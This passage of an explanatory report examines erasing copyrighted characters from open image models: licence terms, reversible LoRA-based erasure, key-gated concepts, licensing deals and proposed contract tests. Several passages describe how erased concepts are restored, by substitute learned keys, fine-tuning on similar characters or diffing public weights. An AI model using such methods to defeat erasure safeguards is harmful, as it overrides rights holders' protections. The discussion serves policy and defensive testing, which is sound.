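Developers of open models try to settle some of this in their licences. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* forbids users to "enable functionality disabled by FLUX Model" by any means. If erasing a character counts as disabling functionality, this rules out deliberate restoration. The clause is a poor fit for the hobbyist's case, because its wording suggests a purpose she didn't have and the same licence allows her to fine-tune the model for non-commercial use.

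Under the licence, she is nevertheless solely responsible for the pictures she makes, and she must either run a filter against infringing content or review her pictures before sharing them. She must also cover the company's losses and legal fees from any claim that arises out of her use of the model, even if the fox came back because the developer erased it poorly. Few hobbyists could pay these costs, and some courts might refuse to enforce the clause against a private person.

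The studio gains little from these terms. The licence gives no rights to outsiders, so the studio cannot enforce the ban on restoration. It can still sue the developer, because a contract between the developer and the hobbyist does not bind the studio. But if the studio itself uses FLUX under this licence, it loses the licence as soon as it files any suit claiming that the model infringes its rights.

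Enforcement is difficult even for the developer. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, as it stood in August 2025, also covered people who run the company's models on their own computers, and allowed the company to suspend or end their access. That changes their legal position but does not remove the model file from their computers. In its public description of the open model *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs reserves the right to contact known deployers at random and check that they use filters or manual review, but it is unlikely to know about a hobbyist who works at home.

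Businesses are easier to reach. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) require customers to delete a model, along with any fine-tuned versions, if the company tells them to. If the fox reappeared in customers' versions, the company could order them all deleted and offer a corrected model, though customers might have to pay for it. The terms don't oblige the company to do this for a rights holder, so the studio would need a separate promise.

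Sites that host LoRAs could also intervene. *LoRAShield* (2025) proposes that platforms such as Civitai edit the weights of uploaded LoRAs to block harmful uses while preserving legitimate ones, without needing any training images. The hobbyist's file would be hard to handle this way because it may contain nothing about the fox and only undo part of the erasure. If so, the platform would have to test it together with the erased model to discover the problem.

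### Plug-in Authorization

For returns that the owner wants, Zhou and colleagues designed Plug-in Authorization, the method that subtracts a LoRA from the model and lets the provider add it back for licensed users. The LoRA's training has two stages. Let $w$ be the original model's weights, $w_L$ the LoRA, $x^*$ the original model's pictures of the fox, and $c$ a general prompt such as "a cartoon animal". The first stage captures the fox:

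$$\min_{w_L}\;\mathbb E\big[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{w+w_L}(x^*_t,c,t)\|^2\,\big].$$

Subtracting the LoRA at this point would leave a model that mostly produces noise for related prompts. The second stage repairs this with pictures $x$ that the original model draws for the general prompt while steering away from the fox's name:

$$\min_{w_L}\;\mathbb E\big[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{w-w_L}(x_t,c,t)\|^2\,\big].$$

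The provider subtracts $w_L$ from the original weights $w$, releases the result, $\tilde w=w-w_L$, and keeps $w_L$ as the add-on. Adding $w_L$ back restores the original model exactly, because it includes the changes from both the removal and the repairs.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with styles and with characters such as Mickey Mouse and R2-D2. They measured success with KID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, much like FID. Here it compares the original model's pictures with the erased model's for the same prompts. It should be high for the removed concept and low for related ones. The table gives KID multiplied by 1,000, with Concept Ablation, the method that replaces a concept with a broader one, for comparison:

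| Removed | Method | Change in the removed concept | Change in related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Concept Ablation | 42 | 12 |
| Van Gogh's style | Plug-in Authorization | 187 | 32 |
| Van Gogh's style | Plug-in Authorization, gentler setting | 58 | 7.4 |
| Characters | Concept Ablation | 50 | 15 |
| Characters | Plug-in Authorization | 131 | 17 |

In the first Van Gogh result, the method changed related styles almost three times as much as Concept Ablation did, which weakens what looks like a large improvement. With the gentler setting, it was better than Concept Ablation at both removing Van Gogh's style and preserving related ones, but by a smaller margin. The result for characters is the most impressive, because the method changed the removed characters far more than Concept Ablation did and the other characters hardly more. It also removed styles from images of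 subjects that were not in the training, such as a street market or a horse in a pasture.

KID shows only that the pictures changed. A model that produced noise whenever someone asked for Mickey Mouse would score very well, and one that drew him in an unusual pose might too. Zhou and colleagues provide sample pictures but no detector scores for the characters. They also did not test whether fine-tuning on other characters would bring back a removed one without the add-on. Their edit changes only the attention layers, so much of the model's information about a character's appearance could remain.

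Restoring one character out of several is no longer exact. Zhou and colleagues found that simply adding several LoRAs together can have unpredictable effects, so they train a new one that imitates the outputs of the separate ones layer by layer. Suppose that $w_1$ removes the fox, $w_2$ removes a bear, and the combined file $w_{12}$ removes both. A customer with a licence for the fox then gets

$$w-w_{12}+w_1=(w-w_2)+(w_1+w_2-w_{12}).$$

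The first bracket is the original model without the bear, which is what the customer should receive. The second is an error that is zero only if the combined file equals the sum of the separate files. In the published samples, adding the file for either Mickey Mouse or Darth Vader restored the right character, so the error may be tolerable.

Image quality also fell as the researchers removed more styles, up to ten, although longer repair training prevented much of the loss. Each time a provider updates the underlying model, it may have to remake every add-on, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge could be costly.

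### Who holds the add-on

The studio might want to keep the only copy of the fox's add-on. This protects the studio only if the provider deletes the original model, because anyone who has both the original and the erased model can calculate the add-on as $w-\tilde w$. The scheme is therefore no use for models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose original version is already public.

If the add-on for an open model leaks, publishing a new version of the model with a different erasure would not help, because people could keep using the leaked add-on with the old version. A leak from a hosted service does much less harm, because outsiders do not have the model the add-on works with.

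A watermark could help trace the source of a leak. *LoRA-Key* (2026) attaches a second LoRA to a shared one, so the pictures carry a hidden message that identifies the LoRA's creator. A studio could adapt this by giving each licensee a copy with a different message. Tracing a leak would not let the studio take back the file, and the watermark's added weights would prevent the restored model from matching the original exactly.

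When a licence ends, a hosted service can stop loading the add-on, so the customer's next request goes to the model with the concept erased. If the customer has downloaded the file, the rights holder must trust them to delete it. Black Forest Labs already requires its commercial customers to delete their models and all fine-tuned versions when their licences end, and to report figures such as the number of images they generate. A studio could demand the same for its add-on and use the reports to calculate royalties.

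Reversibility is a flaw if a company has presented the erasure as permanent, but it also has uses. The provider can restore a character that it removed by mistake, for example at the request of someone who did not own it, or one whose copyright has expired. If a rights holder licenses a character, the provider can restore it without training on new pictures, which might produce a slightly different version. A studio that never wants its character restored should refuse reversible erasure, because the provider deliberately keeps everything it needs to bring the character back.

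### Keys and permissions

Later designs, and some from the same period, control access in other ways. Bui, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts*, leave the concept in the model and hide it behind a secret key. The key $p$ is a learned embedding that enters the cross-attention layers along with the prompt. For a hidden concept $c$ and a neutral one $c_*$, training minimises

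$$\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_*)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c,p)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c)\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original parameters. The first term makes the model treat the concept's name as neutral, and the second makes it draw the concept as before when it receives the key.

Bui and colleagues hid five of ten kinds of object at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a key that could restore them. A classifier found the hidden objects in 0.8 per cent of images made without the key and 71.5 per cent of those made with it, compared with 78.0 per cent for the original model's objects. The figure for the other five kinds was 75.3 per cent when the researchers had listed them for protection, but 26.6 per cent when they had not.

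With an open model, a key gives the rights holder less control than a separate add-on, because the public weights contain the fox by design. Someone with pictures of the fox could search for a substitute key, much as Pham and colleagues found learned words that brought back concepts after other erasures. A former licensee who kept the key could also keep using it with every copy of that version.

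*DyME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reverses the role of the add-on by training a separate erasing LoRA for each concept. The service switches on only those each request calls for, so the provider would license the fox to one customer by leaving the fox's LoRA off for them. The benchmark groups characters by series and brand, as a real removal request might. The combined score for erasure and preservation stayed above 90 per cent as the list of concepts grew.

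If a provider loses the add-on in Plug-in Authorization, the fox stays erased from the public model. In *DyME*, the fox returns whenever the LoRA that erases it is missing, or when the software fails to recognise the fox in a prompt that describes it without naming it. Plug-in Authorization therefore suits an owner who worries more about unauthorised pictures than about lost licence income.

A hosted service doesn't have to give customers a key. In *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group that tested internal features), the provider checks a customer's subscription at every request and adds hidden control words to the prompt. Subscribers get a full picture with a watermark that identifies them, trial users get a blurred preview, and everyone else gets a black image. The method controls access to the whole service, but a provider could use the same check to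 decide whether to load the fox's add-on.

*GoodDiffusion* (2026) builds the permission check into the model. The model produces a usable result only if the input image carries a predefined signature, and otherwise returns a warning. The tests covered repairs to existing images, such as sharpening them or filling in missing parts, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a character requested in a text prompt.

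### How quickly a character licence can end

Disney's recent agreements show why providers may need to remove licensed characters at short notice. When Disney announced its licence to OpenAI in December 2025, it expected Sora and ChatGPT Images to start producing its characters in early 2026. The three-year agreement covered hundreds of characters, according to Fortune (2025). Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, told the magazine that AI companies must either aggressively filter prompts and pictures or make deals with rights holders, and that licensing was much more of a "win-win".

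Less than four months later, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney was to have been paid entirely in stock warrants. When such a partnership ends, a provider that had trained its main model on the studio's characters would find them difficult to remove, whereas one that kept them in an add-on could stop loading it the same day.

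Disney has since made other arrangements. Lang (2026) reports in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* that Disney turned to TikTok in August 2026 for fan-made shorts featuring its characters. In November, Adobe (2026) announced a partnership with Disney through Firefly Foundry. Manfredi (2026) reports in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* that the two companies will work on generative models tailored to Disney's properties.

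A character is simpler to control in a model made for its owner than in a general generator. The general model then doesn't need to draw the character, and if the partnership ends, the companies have only one model to deal with. Smaller studios probably can't get such an arrangement, so the terms on which a general model removes their characters matter more to them.

### Terms for a removal agreement

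A developer cannot honestly promise that the fox will never return to an open model. It can promise that the fox will not return under certain tests, and that it will act if it does. An agreement could include the following terms:

| Term | What the studio and developer could agree for the fox |
|---|---|
| Method | Whether the developer will filter prompts, erase the fox, leave it out of the next training run, or combine these |
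| Models | Every version that the developer distributes or hosts, and what happens to the original |
| Tests | Prompts with the fox's name and with descriptions of it, a search for a learned word, and fine-tuning on other cartoon animals |
| Pass mark | The number of images, the detector and the highest acceptable score, all fixed before the erasure |
| Comparison | The same tests on a newly invented character that the model has never seen |
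| Repetition | New tests before each release, and after each later erasure or merger with another model |
| Duty to act | A deadline for withdrawing a failed version, erasing the fox again and telling commercial customers to delete their copies |
| Reversibility | Whether an add-on exists, who holds it, and when they must delete it |

Agreeing on the tests in advance prevents the developer from choosing prompts that its model happens to pass. It also protects the developer from a studio that keeps trying new tests until one restores the erased concept. The agreement should let both sides add tests for future versions of the model, because researchers regularly find new ways to restore concepts.

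The statistical limit from *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* could serve as a pass mark, recalculated after every update. At least some companies can test models before each release, since Black Forest Labs (2026) had Cinder test all five of its open FLUX.2 models before publishing them, though the tests were for unsafe content.

The pass mark must allow for the detector's mistakes. If it wrongly detects the fox in one picture out of 1,000, it will produce about three false alarms in 3,000 pictures, so a person should check every picture it flags. The comparison character would show whether the model learns the fox more easily than it learns another character.

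The duty to act should cover only what the developer can influence. In the hobbyist's case, the studio could show that training the model on images of a badger, an otter and a raccoon brings back the fox, and the developer would then have to correct its model and recall commercial copies. The developer should not have to pay for a restoration by someone who trained the model on the studio's own films.

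### Costs and confidentiality

Testing one character takes little computing time, but the total grows with the number of requests. If a picture takes three seconds to generate, testing the erased model and five fine-tuned copies with 3,000 pictures each would take the developer 15 hours on one graphics card. At the speed of Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth runs, fine-tuning the copies for 1,000 steps each would add about 40 minutes, and the developer could use the same copies to test other characters.

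For 1,000 characters, generating the pictures would take one graphics card about 20 months. With 300 pictures per model, it would take two months, but finding no foxes would then show only that the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, rather than below 0.1 per cent. A large company could easily run either test. Even the smaller one could be too much for a volunteer who publishes merged models, especially if people also have to check the flagged pictures.

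Strict terms could leave owners with no protection, because small developers might refuse to erase anything. Owners could reasonably require the full tests only for widely used models and accept the shorter version for others. Trade associations could also maintain shared test sets and run them for small developers, and the studios could help pay for this.

It is harder to keep the removal confidential. If an erased open model and its original are both public, Deng and colleagues can often work out which concepts the developer removed. This doesn't harm a studio that has openly demanded the removal of its fox. An illustrator might be more cautious, since users who resent the removal could make and share LoRAs of the illustrator's style in response. Published test results that name the illustrator would create the same risk.

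An independent auditor could keep the names and test results confidential, but this would not hide the changes in the weights. The developer could erase other concepts as decoys so that outsiders would not know which removals people had requested. Each decoy deprives users of a harmless ability and may reduce image quality. An illustrator who wants privacy may do better to ask hosted services for a prompt filter and to ask for their work to be excluded from the next model's training data.
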